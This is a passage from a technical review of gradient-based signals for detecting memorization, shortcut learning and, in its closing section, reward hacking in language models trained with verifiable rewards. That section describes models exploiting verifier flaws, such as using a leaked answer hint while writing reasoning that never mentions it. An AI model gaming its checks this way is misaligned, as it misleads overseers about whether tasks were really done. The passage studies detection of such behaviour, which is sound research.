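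The method splits the change in a text's loss during one training step into a contribution from each example in the batch, plus contributions from weight decay and from Adam's memory of earlier gradients. For text x and training example z,

contribution of z = −|gradient on x| × |update from z| × alignment

where alignment is the cosine of the angle between the gradient on x and the part of the update that comes from z. The gradient on x is an average along the path of the step, which makes the contributions add up exactly to the change in loss. For a small step of plain gradient descent, the formula reduces to the inner product that Fort and colleagues used for stiffness.

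In the 1-billion-parameter model, the groups differed as follows for most of training:

| Texts | Alignment with their own update | Alignment with updates from other data |
|---|---|---|
| Recited | 0.3 to 0.4 | negative, and falling |
| Recollected | about 0.25 | near zero |
| Controls | about 0.18 | near zero |

Eichin and colleagues conclude that self-alignment enables memorization, but self-alignment doesn't measure disagreement between examples. With plain gradient descent and a small step, it would be 1 for every text, because the update is the gradient multiplied by the learning rate. It is lower here mainly because Adam divides each parameter's gradient by its recent typical size. For example, if the gradient is (1, 1) and the typical sizes are 1 and 0.1, the update is proportional to (1, 10) and self-alignment is 0.77. A high value therefore mostly means that a text's gradient is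 concentrated in parameters that Adam rescales by similar amounts.

Alignment with other data is much closer to minibatch disagreement. For recited texts, this alignment was positive until about step 128, then turned negative and kept falling. Eichin and colleagues infer that other data constantly overwrite these texts, so the model needs repeated copies to retain them. Recollected texts are closer to what Feldman means by memorization, since the model learned them from only a few copies. But their alignment with other data was about the same as the controls', so a monitor based on conflict with the rest of the data would have missed them.

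The team also trained a simple classifier at each checkpoint to tell memorized texts from controls. At step 10,000, its accuracy was 84.4% using the texts' loss alone, 75.0% using the gradient features alone, and 90.6% using both. Adding the gradient features to the loss therefore let it classify eight more of the 128 texts correctly. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, adding them raised accuracy from 77.3% to 88.3%. Self-alignment added little to what the loss provided. Early in training, the most useful addition was the length of the gradient on the text, which measures how sensitive the text's loss is to any update.

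The contributions also showed where the model stores the texts. Zeroing the 0.002% of parameters that had contributed most to fitting the memorized texts stopped the model from reproducing them and raised its loss on the controls by less than 0.1. This is good causal evidence that the calculation finds the right parameters, although zeroing them after training doesn't show how to prevent memorization.

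The updates were simulations. Pythia's public checkpoints don't include the optimizer's state, so the team left out Adam's running average of earlier gradients and estimated the typical gradient sizes from 256 other sequences. They also inserted the 128 texts into a new batch instead of finding the steps at which the model had trained on them.

### How other examples weaken memorization

In *Background Gradients Shape Memorization in Flow Matching*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested how other training data affects the memorization of an image. They trained models that turn random noise into images of a requested class, repeating certain target images a fixed number of times and varying the other images of the same class. When the other images were 25 images repeated 16 times each, the models copied 80.7% of the targets at least once. This fell to 18.0% when they were 400 different images.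 The models trained on 400 different images also learned more slowly, but after twice as many steps the rates were still 78.0% and 30.0%.

To find out why, the team trained two identical copies of a model further on the same background images, but gave the ten target images to only one copy. The difference between the copies' parameters is the change caused by the targets. The background images also produce different gradients in the two copies, and this difference is the background's response to the targets.

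The team then took models trained on repeated background images and swapped in the response that different images would have produced. The share of generated images that copied a target fell from 2.52% to 1.60%. The reverse swap raised the share from 0.44% to 1.25%. Random changes of the same size had less effect. When the targets no longer appeared in training, about 90% of the effect came from the part of the swap that lay along the targets' own parameter change.

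So the different images reduced copying largely by pulling the parameters back towards the values they would have had without the targets. This fits the results for recited text. It also complicates the use of disagreement as a warning sign, because a strong conflict between an example and the rest of the data can mean that training is undoing the memorization of that example.

### Gradient coherence over simulated time

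*Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning* (Amarel, Hengartner and colleagues, 2026) used gradient agreement to study models of fluid flow. These models are autoregressive, meaning that they predict the next state of the fluid and then use that prediction as input for the following one. The same equations govern every moment of a flow, so if a model had learned them, a gradient step on any one moment should improve its predictions for all moments. Instead, the gradients from one moment mainly affected predictions for nearby moments, and they had almost no effect on flows with a different type of starting condition.

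This decay occurs over the fluid's simulated time, not over training, and it was present throughout training. Amarel and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the models interpolate between nearby examples instead of learning a general law. But they measured it on held-out simulations and never checked whether a prediction depended on a particular simulation having been in the training set. The result shows that the models share little between different moments, which can happen without memorization. For example, a model could have separate rules for early and late flow and apply both successfully to new simulations.

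### Predicting memorization before fine-tuning

Per-example gradients can also be useful before training begins. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) fine-tuned models from three families (Pythia, Qwen and Llama), continuing their training on new data. They used six datasets and made a single pass over 1 million sequences in each run. They counted a sequence as memorized if the fine-tuned model, given 50 tokens, produced the next 50 exactly and the original model did not.

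They computed six features of each sequence using only the original model:

- how well the text compresses
- its perplexity, a measure of average loss, and how much the loss varies between tokens
- the length of its gradient, and the absolute and relative fall in its loss after one gradient step on that sequence alone

A classifier then learned from one fine-tuning run which feature values are associated with memorization. The table shows its AUC for the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

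| Dataset | Share memorized | Loss features | Gradient features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb (web pages) | 0.015% | 0.962 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| PG-19 (books) | 0.053% | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| OpenWebMath (mathematics) | 0.31% | 0.927 | 0.950 | 0.983 |
| The Stack (code) | 2.56% | 0.897 | 0.932 | 0.944 |
| WildChat (chatbot conversations) | 4.09% | 0.865 | 0.822 | 0.900 |
| Enron (emails) | 4.59% | 0.970 | 0.980 | 0.985 |

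Across all three families, the gradient features alone beat the loss features alone in 13 of 18 comparisons. But the two sets overlap heavily. Using all the features improved on the loss features by an average of only 0.032 in the table, and some of that comes from compressibility. The benefit can look larger when only the riskiest 1% of sequences are inspected. On OpenWebMath, that 1% contained 73.5% of the memorized sequences when ranked by the full classifier and 39.1% when ranked by perplexity alone. On WildChat, the two were nearly equal, at 7.2% and 7.3%. The full classifier also had labels from an earlier run, so the gain on OpenWebMath can't be attributed entirely to the gradients.

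The classifier generalized well to new data. When Borkar and colleagues trained it on one dataset and tested it on another with the same Pythia model, its AUC averaged 0.961, excluding tests on WildChat, where it ranged from 0.765 to 0.849. The average was 0.964 when the classifier was trained and tested within one model family, and 0.924 when it was tested on a different family. Switching families lowered the AUC of the gradient features (from 0.946 to 0.907) more than that of the loss features (from 0.942 to 0.924).

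Removing the 10% of The Stack predicted to be most at risk of memorization before fine-tuning a Qwen model cut the share of memorized sequences from 3.72% to 1.87%, whereas removing a random 10% cut it only to 3.65%.

None of these features compares the gradients of different examples, though. For a small step, the fall in loss is about the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient, so even the one-step test depends on the size of a single gradient. The study shows that per-example gradients contain information about future memorization, but it doesn't test gradient disagreement.

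Much of the memorized text also consisted of phrases that recur in the data. Borkar and colleagues compared memorized and unmemorized OpenWebMath sequences that had a similar starting loss and that the model learned equally fast. The eight-token phrases in the median memorized sequence appeared a total of 4,700 times elsewhere in the fine-tuning data, compared with 35 for the median unmemorized sequence. Deleting a memorized sequence would leave most of its phrases in the data, so many of these sequences would probably score low on Feldman's measure even though the model reproduces them word for word.

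### Gradients with respect to the image

In image classifiers, memorized examples tend to be the hard ones. Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, in *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients* (2026), observe that networks learn images with low memorization scores early and images with high scores late. By contrast, the text that language models memorized usually had a low loss before fine-tuning, or a loss that fell quickly. Most of this difference arises because memorization means different things in the two cases. A network needs to have trained on a strange or mislabelled photograph to give it its assigned label, while the text that is easiest to recite is often predictable or repeated. Flagging examples whose gradients stay large could therefore catch memorized photographs but miss recited text.

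Ravikumar and colleagues propose a signal called the cumulative sample gradient, which adds up the size of the loss gradient with respect to an image, rather than the parameters, over the course of training. This gradient describes how the loss would change if the pixels changed and the network stayed the same, so it doesn't show whether two images push the parameters in the same direction.

They chose it because it costs almost nothing. Every image has its own pixels, so ordinary training software can produce a separate input gradient for each one, whereas it adds up the parameter gradients over the whole batch. The two kinds of gradient are related, however. If the first layer multiplies the image x by a weight matrix W, then

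|gradient with respect to x| ≤ |W| × |gradient with respect to W| / |x|

An image that has almost no effect on the first-layer weights must have a small input gradient, unless those weights are very large. Their theory also links an image's cumulative gradient to how long the network takes to learn the image and to the image's memorization score.

The average input gradient rises during training, peaks at about the same time as the overall size of the network's weights, and then declines. Ravikumar and colleagues therefore suggest stopping training when the weights are largest, which requires no validation set. Like coherence, input gradients shrink as the network fits its examples, so adding them up over training ranks examples more reliably than measuring them once at the end.

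### Loss curvature as a rival

Curvature measures how quickly a gradient changes. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, estimate it by changing every pixel of an image x by a tiny amount, up or down at random, and comparing the input gradients:

curvature around x ∝ average of |gradient at changed image − gradient at x|²

The curvature estimate is an average over ten random changes and then over all epochs. High curvature suggests that the network has bent its decision boundary tightly around an image, as it would to fit a lone exception.

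Curvature had a cosine similarity of 0.82 with Feldman and Zhang's published memorization scores on CIFAR-100, and 0.72 on ImageNet. These figures make the relationship look stronger than it is, because scores of either kind are rarely negative, so even unrelated scores would have a positive cosine similarity. If each measure independently gave half the images a score of 1 and the other half 0, the cosine similarity would still be 0.5.

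Curvature also revealed duplicate images with conflicting labels, which the published scores had missed. When Garg and colleagues trained without weight decay, these duplicates made up 45 of the 100 ImageNet images with the highest curvature. Feldman's score handles such pairs badly because a network must give identical images the same label. The chances of getting each one right therefore add up to at most 1, so at least one of them must have a score of 0.5 or less.

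In diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, curvature is a better sign of memorization for the whole model than for single images. In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on 128 to 10,240 images. The average curvature around training images rose with the share of generated images that were copies. On a set of face photographs, the curvature around new images diverged from the curvature around training images just as copying accelerated. On ImageNet, the loss on new images kept falling while the models memorized, so ordinary early stopping would not have helped. The paper's proposed stopping signal also came late on ImageNet, when most of the models were already copying heavily.

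Curvature did not predict how often the model would copy an individual image, so Sule and colleagues turned to the curvature around an image in a model that never trained on it. They prove that this curvature limits how much the image's loss can change when the image is added to the training set. The intuition is that the model has probably trained on a similar image, where its loss is low, and the loss can't rise much between the two images unless the curvature is high. The bound contains a constant that can grow with the number of training images, so it may be very loose.

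They checked this by retraining without the ten most memorized images. Curvature in the new model roughly followed the effect of the removal for most of training, but not at the end. Since all ten images were heavily memorized, the test can't show whether curvature distinguishes them from images the model hadn't memorized.

Other detectors for diffusion models use the length of a gradient. These models estimate the direction in which changing an image would make it more probable, and many detectors measure the length of the difference between two such estimates. Asthana and Belagiannis (2026) prove in *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models Through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability* that this works mainly when the log-probability behaves the same way in every direction.

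Whether memorization goes with high or low curvature depends on whether one varies the input or the weights. Goodfire's *understanding memorization via loss curvature* measures curvature with respect to the weights, averaged over many examples. Weight directions that many examples use have high curvature, because changing the weights along them raises the loss on all of those examples. Directions that store one memorized item have low average curvature, because changing them affects little else. The loss can therefore have high curvature with respect to a memorized photograph's pixels but low average curvature along the weight directions that store it.

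### Tests against retraining and against wrong labels

The clearest comparison of these signals used Feldman and Zhang's published scores. It included TracIn, which uses parameter gradients from saved checkpoints, and cumulative sample loss, which needs no gradients. Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Memorization Estimation*, had introduced the latter, which simply adds up an image's loss over training. PaperNotes' *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients*, a summary of the 2026 paper, lists these correlations with the published scores:

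| Signal | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative loss | 0.79 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Cumulative input gradient | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.1–0.3 |
| TracIn | 0.71 | too expensive | 26 |
| Input curvature | 0.49 | 0.33 | 14 |

Simply recording the loss gave the best match, and the main advantage of input gradients was that they required less computation. This advantage comes from stopping early, so it is smaller when loss recording also stops early.

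These signals look almost equally good when tested on planted wrong labels. According to PaperNotes, cumulative loss, cumulative input gradients and curvature all detected wrong labels on CIFAR-100 with an AUC of about 0.99, yet their correlations with the retraining scores on the same dataset ranged from 0.49 to 0.79. A wrong label is an extreme case that almost any measure of difficulty will detect, but a rare, correctly labelled photograph is much harder to tell from an ordinary difficult one. Results on wrong labels also depend on the setup. In their own experiments, Garg and colleagues found an AUC of only 0.84 for curvature on CIFAR-100 with 10% wrong labels.

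The evidence for agreement between examples is weaker by this standard. Chatterjee's separation of correctly labelled from mislabelled digits and the evidence that gradient-weight alignment can pick out single memorized images both relied on deliberately wrong labels. The two language-model studies measured memorization by verbatim reproduction, which repetition in the training data can produce even when no single copy makes a difference. Yin, Wei and colleagues compared training with and without the target images, but for ten images at a time, and they were testing a cause of memorization rather than a way to rank examples.

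None of these studies checked whether the images whose parameter gradients disagree most with the average also have the highest retraining scores. Retraining scores are already published for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so the experiment would take only one new training run. The cumulative loss should serve as the baseline, because a gradient signal that predicts the scores no better than the loss does would take extra computation and add no information.

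## Shortcuts shared by most of the training data

Agreement between per-example gradients shows that the examples share a useful feature, but not whether it is the one the network should learn. A shortcut that holds in most of the training data makes gradients agree just as a genuine pattern does, so the measures score both the same way.

### A watermark in place of a pattern

Suppose the shared feature in the "real" toy dataset is a photographer's watermark whose color matches the label. All the statistics stay the same, including the noise scale of 0.6 and the m-coherence of 2.5, because the calculation uses only the inputs and labels, which are the same whatever the feature represents. Training is also unchanged, so the weight on the watermark ends at 0.8. The model does well on new pictures from the same photographer, but it predicts 0 for pictures without a watermark and gets every picture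 wrong if another photographer reverses the colors. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* mentions a similar case, in which image classifiers relied on photographers' tags.

A perfect detector of memorization would also miss these shortcuts. The model would still classify each training example correctly if that example were left out of training, so it has memorized nothing in Feldman's sense.

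A shortcut can even have a higher GSNR than the genuine pattern. In Colored MNIST, a standard test for shortcuts, the task is to predict whether a handwritten digit is below 5. A quarter of the labels are wrong, so the digit's shape predicts the label 75% of the time. Its color predicts the label 90% of the time in one half of the training data and 80% in the other, or 85% overall. If color and shape were two equally strong features of a linear model, the color's weight would start with a GSNR of 0.96 and the shape's with 0.33, so treating high GSNR as a sign of a real pattern would favor the color.

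Most shortcuts have exceptions, which might seem to give them away. Take ten examples, each with a private feature and the watermark, and compare a watermark that fits all ten labels with one that is reversed in a single example:

| | Fits all ten | Reversed in one |
|---|---|---|
| Squared length of the average gradient | 1.1 | 0.74 |
| Average squared gradient length | 2 | 2 |
| Noise scale | 0.82 | 1.70 |
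| m-coherence | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Cosine between the average gradients of two random halves | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Cosine between the first nine examples' average gradient and the tenth's | 0.67 | −0.67 |

The exception lowers m-coherence to 3.7, but it would also be 3.7 on a harder dataset where all ten examples shared a genuine feature about 0.65 times as strong as the watermark.

Comparing random minibatches doesn't help, because they all contain the shortcut in roughly the same proportion. If the watermark fits 90% of a large dataset, a random batch of 128 contains about 13 exceptions, give or take 3 or 4. The average push on the watermark's weight is then 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between batches, so all the batches push the model towards the shortcut. The last row of the table instead separates the examples by whether the watermark fits, which changes the cosine from 0.67 to −0.67.

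### Comparing gradients between environments

In practice, nobody knows in advance which examples are exceptions. But engineers often know where their data came from, and a shortcut may hold more often in one hospital's images than in another's. Researchers call such subsets of the data "environments", and several training methods compare gradients between environments instead of between random batches.

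Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020), in *Learning explanations that are hard to vary*, argue that averaging gradients works like a logical "or", since a direction enters the update even if only one environment supports it. Their alternative, the AND-mask, computes one gradient for each of d environments and updates a parameter only if

|number of positive gradients − number of negative gradients| ≥ τ × d

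where τ is a threshold between 0 and 1. With ten environments and τ = 0.8, at least nine have to agree.

We can see the effect by adding a faint genuine feature to the ten toy examples, one fifth as strong as the watermark and correct for all ten. If the exception is in its own environment and τ is 1, the two environments push the watermark's weight in opposite directions, so the mask blocks it. The mask also blocks the private features, since each occurs in only one environment. The model therefore learns to classify every example correctly using only the genuine feature.

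In the main test by Parascandolo and colleagues, the genuine pattern was a hard-to-learn pair of intertwined spirals, and each environment had its own easy shortcut. Only the AND-mask reached perfect accuracy on new environments. The other methods tested included dropout, weight penalties, batch normalization and two that, like the AND-mask, used the environment labels.

The team also applied the mask to CIFAR-10, treating each image as its own environment. This stopped a network from memorizing random labels but still let it generalize when the labels were correct. When a quarter of the labels were shuffled, the network tended to predict the true class of the mislabelled images. The mask worked well against memorization, but it would not stop the network from learning a common shortcut. In a batch of 80 images where the watermark matches the label in 90%, 72 images push the watermark's weight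 one way and 8 push it the other. The difference of 64 is 0.8 of the batch, so the mask would allow the update at any threshold up to 0.8.

Even with proper environments, comparing signs isn't enough if the shortcut helps in all of them. On Colored MNIST, the color predicts the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, so both push its weight in the same direction. Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2021), in *Fishr*, compare the variance of the gradients instead. For the simple linear model, the color's weight starts with a gradient variance of 0.36 in the first environment and 0.64 in the second, so the difference is easy to see. Their method adds a penalty to the loss:

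penalty = average over environments of |variances in the environment − average variances|²

The variances form a list with one entry per parameter. The test data reverses the link between color and label, so a network that uses only color gets 10% accuracy there, while one that uses only shape gets 75%. Plain training, which pools the environments and minimizes the average loss, reached 86.4% on the training data and 14.0% on the test data. Fishr reached 69.6% on the training data and 71.2% on the test data.

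On larger image networks, Ramé and colleagues computed the penalty only for the last layer, because storing per-example gradients for the other layers would have taken too much memory. A monitor limited to one layer might miss some shortcut learning. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) finds that it involves the whole network, with early layers mostly encoding the shortcut and late layers mostly forgetting the genuine features.

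### Rewarding agreement between environments

Another approach changes the loss so that training favors parameters at which the environments' gradients agree. Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, minimize

loss − γ × average inner product between the gradients of different environments

where γ sets the weight of agreement. They illustrate it with a linear model and two training environments. A genuine feature gives the right label 93% of the time in both, while each environment also has its own shortcut that is right 97% of the time. Plain training learns both shortcuts and scores 97% in training, but only 57% in a third environment where neither works. Gradient matching scores 93% in both cases.

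Minimizing this loss directly requires second derivatives, so Shi and colleagues use an approximation called Fish. It copies the model, trains the copy on one minibatch from each environment in turn, and then moves the original part of the way towards the copy. For small steps, this increases the inner product between the environments' gradients. The minibatches must come from different environments, because using batches from a single environment encourages agreement only within that environment.

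It is unclear whether Fish works for the intended reason. Shi and colleagues found that it increased agreement between the environments' gradients, whereas plain training reduced it. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports that the gradients agreed less under Fish than in plain training on Colored MNIST and PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The angles between Fish's updates and the environments' gradients also fluctuated considerably.

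Shi and colleagues also criticize a related method that minimizes the differences between environments' gradients. If a network fits every environment perfectly, all the gradients are zero and so don't differ, even if the network relies entirely on shortcuts. Monitoring the differences would miss the shortcuts for the same reason, so an engineer would have to compare the gradients before the network has fitted every environment.

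*Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (2026) applies a softer version of the AND-mask to language models, training one model on another's reasoning. It takes groups of matching examples from different domains and shrinks each entry of the gradient according to how much the domains conflict, rather than using a sharp cutoff.

### Opposite uses of GSNR

GSNR measures agreement for a single parameter, and two methods meant to cope with new environments use it in opposite ways. *Domain Generalization Guided by Gradient Signal to Noise Ratio of Parameters* (Michalkiewicz, Faraki and colleagues, 2023) treats strong agreement as a possible warning. At each training step, its method switches off the parts of the network with the highest GSNR, so the network has to find less dominant features, which may work better in new environments.

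Cho and colleagues share the worry about dominant features, but their optimizer, GENIE, multiplies each parameter's step by

(GSNR + 1/n) / expected squared gradient

where n is the number of training examples. If we write out the expected squared gradient as the squared mean plus the variance divided by n, this factor turns out to be exactly 1/variance. For a given average gradient, GENIE therefore takes larger steps on parameters where the examples agree more. A watermark that fits every label would get the largest step of all, although the practical version of the method limits the effect.

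Both papers report good results. GENIE averaged 66.9% accuracy over five image benchmarks, compared with 63.3% for Adam and 65.3% for the best other optimizer tested. Its largest gain over Adam was on TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs, where accuracy rose from 44.4% to 52.0%. GENIE doesn't use environment labels, so these gains can't come from detecting a conflict between environments. If muting high-GSNR parameters and favoring them can both help, better accuracy is weak evidence about whether high GSNR marks a shortcut.

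### The case for plain training

Many methods for coping with new environments have failed to beat plain training in a fair comparison. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a benchmark called DomainBed and used it to compare plain training with eight specialized methods on seven datasets. Each method got 20 random choices of settings, and the study was repeated three times, for a total of 45,900 trained networks. Carefully tuned plain training matched or beat the specialized methods overall. It also beat the best published results on four datasets, including PACS (85.7% against 84.5%), though part of that gain probably came from using a larger network than most earlier work did.

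Unlike the AND-mask, Fish and Fishr, none of those eight methods compared gradients between environments. Ramé and colleagues later tested all three on DomainBed. The middle column of the table is calculated from their results for the individual datasets.

| Method | Colored MNIST | Average of the other six datasets | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 57.8 | 70.5 | 68.7 |
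| AND-mask | 58.6 | 69.0 | 67.5 |
| Fish | 61.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| Fishr | 68.8 | 71.1 | 70.8 |

The AND-mask hardly helped on Colored MNIST, as one would expect when the gradients from two environments point in the same direction, and it did worse than plain training on the other datasets. Fishr did best, but its lead over plain training shrinks from 2.1 points to 0.6 without Colored MNIST. The team chose each method's settings for these figures using data from the test environment, which an engineer preparing for an unknown environment wouldn't have.

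Later work supports the objection. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites a 2025 result in which ERM++, an improved recipe for plain training, beat all recent methods on DomainBed. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) gives the strength of plain training as the reason for benchmarking models that combine several kinds of data.

However, these benchmarks mostly test changes in appearance rather than shortcuts. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in every dataset except Colored MNIST, the environment changes what the images look like but probably not how they relate to the labels, as when a dog is drawn as a sketch instead of photographed. Plain training can handle such changes by learning from varied images, whereas on Colored MNIST it learned to use the color. The results are therefore strong reasons not to expect gradient matching to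 improve accuracy in general. They are weaker evidence about whether a conflict between environments can reveal a shortcut, because a monitor only has to detect the conflict, not train a better network.

### Where the environment labels come from

Some datasets already come with environment labels. PACS divides its images by style, and hospital records usually show which site took an X-ray. In another test of the AND-mask, a network learned to imitate a skilled player of the video game CoinRun, and each of the 64 training levels served as an environment. Nobody needs to know what the shortcut is to use labels like these, but they help only if the shortcut varies between environments. If every hospital uses the same watermark, splitting the data by hospital won't reveal that the watermark is a shortcut.

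Group labels, which name both the class and the suspected shortcut (such as "waterbird on water"), are more precise but harder to get. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) notes that creating them takes expert knowledge and a lot of manual work, and that they can miss subtle shortcuts like a handful of pixels. Researchers have tried to infer the groups from the examples a network misclassifies, from clusters in its internal signals, or with models that describe images in words. Many of these methods still need some labelled validation data to specify which shortcut to remove.

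ShortcutProbe works without group labels. It looks for internal features shared by images that belong to different classes but that the network assigns to the same one, then retrains the last layer to stop relying on those features. Zheng and colleagues prefer to search images the network hasn't trained on, because it may have memorized its training images and so make too few mistakes on them to reveal the shortcut.

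### Learning the shortcut and memorizing the exceptions

In the cow-and-camel simulation by Bayat and colleagues, the network memorized the exceptions to the shortcut, which should have pushed it to learn the genuine feature. They also proved a version of this result for a linear classifier with a very large training set and a vanishingly small weight penalty. If the examples have enough private features and the shortcut is strong enough, the classifier fits every training example, but its predictions on new examples follow the shortcut.

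The ten toy examples with the faint genuine feature show how this happens. Without private features, the only way to fit both the nine ordinary examples and the exception is to ignore the watermark. With private features, gradient descent from zero finds a different solution:

- the watermark contributes 0.62 to the prediction for an ordinary example, and the genuine feature contributes 0.14
- the private feature contributes 0.23 for each ordinary example and 1.48 for the exception

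The model predicts all ten training examples perfectly. But for a new example with a reversed watermark, it predicts 0.14 − 0.62 = −0.48, which is wrong. If we retrain without the exception, the model gets it wrong, but if we leave out any ordinary example instead, the model still gets that example right. In Feldman's sense, then, the model has memorized only the exception.

Bayat and colleagues found the same tendency on Waterbirds. They estimated how much each training image affects the network's prediction for that image, a measure close to Feldman's score. Images that broke the pattern, such as waterbirds on land, had higher scores than images that fitted it.

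This suggests a way to detect some shortcuts from gradients. In the toy model, training fits the ordinary examples first, and the exception comes to dominate the gradient. With small steps, the exception's share of the total squared gradient length rises from 10% at the start to 91% late in training, while m-coherence falls from 3.8 to about 0.6. If the watermark fitted all ten labels, m-coherence would stay constant. Disagreement concentrated in a few examples late in training could therefore mean that a network has learned a shortcut and is now memorizing the exceptions. Detecting this would require measuring the gradients of individual examples, because average coherence also falls in healthy runs.

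Predictions on held-out examples provide a simpler signal. Bayat and colleagues trained two networks, each on a random half of the data, and recorded each network's predictions for the half it hadn't seen. Their method, memorization-aware training, then increases the loss on examples where these held-out predictions were wrong. On Waterbirds, it raised accuracy on the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy from 72.6% to 88.1%, while average accuracy fell by about 7 points. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, accuracy on the worst group rose from 47.2% to 90.5%. Both results used group labels for the validation data, but not for the training data. To improve on this method, a gradient signal would have to identify exceptions that held-out predictions don't, or identify them with less computation.

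### Telling exceptions from wrong labels

A wrong label can produce the same late disagreement as an exception. The table below compares two versions of the ten-example dataset. In the first, the tenth example has a reversed watermark. In the second, the tenth example has a wrong label, so both the watermark and the genuine feature contradict the label.

| | Exception | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
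| m-coherence at the start | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| m-coherence late in training | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| The tenth example's share of squared gradient length, late | 91% | 90% |
| Cosine between its gradient and an ordinary example's | −0.47 | −0.51 |

A cow on sand and a camel on sand mislabelled "cow" have almost indistinguishable gradients, because they differ only in the genuine feature, the animal, which a network that relies on the background has barely learned to detect. The stronger the shortcut, the harder it is to tell the two examples apart by their gradients.

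Confusing rare groups with outliers leads to the wrong remedy. *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering* (2022) describes this problem for methods based on the loss. Giving more weight to high-loss examples to help rare groups also makes the network overfit wrong labels and corrupted images, while discarding those examples may discard the rare groups. The paper proposes clustering the gradients instead. In a simple classifier, the gradients of correctly classified examples shrink towards zero, while those of misclassified examples remain arranged much like the original features. A rare group can then form its own cluster, with outliers outside it. This method uses the direction of the gradients as well as their size, but it works only if the features separate the rare group from mislabeled examples.

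In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and followed groups of 50 images. In one group, they made the images unusual by changing their pixels but kept the correct labels. In another, they gave typical images the wrong label. When they changed the unusual images in the same direction, the group's gradient lined up closely with the direction in which the loss curved most sharply. When they changed the images just as much but in random directions, this alignment collapsed. So unusual images need to have something in common to act as a group.

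The size of the gradients depended on the loss. With cross-entropy, the unusual images' gradients shrank as the network became confident about them, while the mislabelled images' gradients persisted. This suggests that large gradients late in training are a sign of wrong labels more than of rare but correct examples. But the comparison is probably too easy, because Kwag and colleagues made the unusual images by moving them away from the other class. A cow on sand looks more like the other class, so a network that relies on the background would take longer to fit it.

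Making the suspect examples count more in training might be a better test than looking at their gradients. Suppose the tenth example in the toy dataset counts as much as the other nine together. If it is an exception to the shortcut, its push on the watermark's weight cancels theirs at the start of training, but the push towards the genuine feature remains. If its label is wrong, the pushes on both features' weights cancel. An engineer could therefore retrain with the suspect examples counting more and check whether accuracy improves on correctly labelled held-out data that include some exceptions. This requires a second training run and a small set of trustworthy labels, but nobody has to identify the shortcut beforehand.

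## Detecting reward hacking from gradients

In reinforcement learning, shortcuts take the form of reward hacking, where the model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the check on its answers instead of doing the task. In 2026, two groups used gradients or parameter updates to detect or prevent it, but neither relied on the total disagreement between examples.

### How a model earns reward without solving the problem

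In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model writes several responses to a prompt, and a program called a verifier gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. For a maths problem it compares the final answer with the known one, and for code it runs tests. In the simplest version, each response changes the parameters in proportion to

(reward − average reward for the prompt) × gradient of ln P(response)

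so responses that the verifier accepts become more likely. The verifier doesn't check the reasoning, so a response can earn full reward by the wrong route.

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, studied two such routes. The first is a leaked hint. They put the answer to each maths problem in the prompt, disguised as a problem ID, and the model learned to write a plausible derivation ending in that number. In one example, it correctly answered 6 with the hint and answered 5 without it, but its reasoning never mentioned the hint. The second is a lucky guess, where the model reasons badly about a multiple-choice question but picks the right option by chance.

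A hint that works on every prompt should make gradients agree, because the whole dataset shares the same shortcut. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, measured this in a small transformer trained on 64 multiplication problems, with a verifier that also accepted one wrong answer per problem. When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, the gradients of those answers had an average cosine of 0.02. When all 64 problems shared one, the cosine was 0.29, compared with 0.03 for correct answers, so treating agreement as a sign of real learning would have favored the hack.

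The shared wrong answer also persisted more through training. Hacks started at about 13% of accepted responses. They fell to 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer, but ended at 16% on average when all problems shared one, with wide variation between runs. At three times the learning rate, the shared wrong answer grew to about 73% of accepted responses.

### Why a detector needs outside information

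*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that the record of a training run, including its gradients, can't in general reveal whether the model is hacking. Suppose two cases have the same prompts, verifier and starting model, but in one every response the verifier accepts is correct, and in the other some accepted responses are wrong. Training proceeds identically in both, because correctness affects it only through the verifier, so any monitor that uses only the training record gives the same output.

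The theorem rules out a guarantee, but a monitor can still work on a particular task if someone adds knowledge about the task, for instance by reading some of the responses. In one of Moya and colleagues' experiments, a model had to replace the digits in a sequence, but the verifier checked only the last two. Ordinary training reached 99.4% acceptance but only 2.2% correctness. They then audited each accepted response with a probability of one quarter and used the gradients of the hacks they found to correct the updates, which raised correctness to 95.2%.

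### Gradient Fingerprint step by step

Wang and colleagues need far fewer labels. Their method, Gradient Fingerprint (GRIFT), takes a set of prompts and responses from one checkpoint and works as follows:

1. Choose the five layers that change the model's internal signals most, judged by the cosine similarity between each layer's signals and those of the layer before it.
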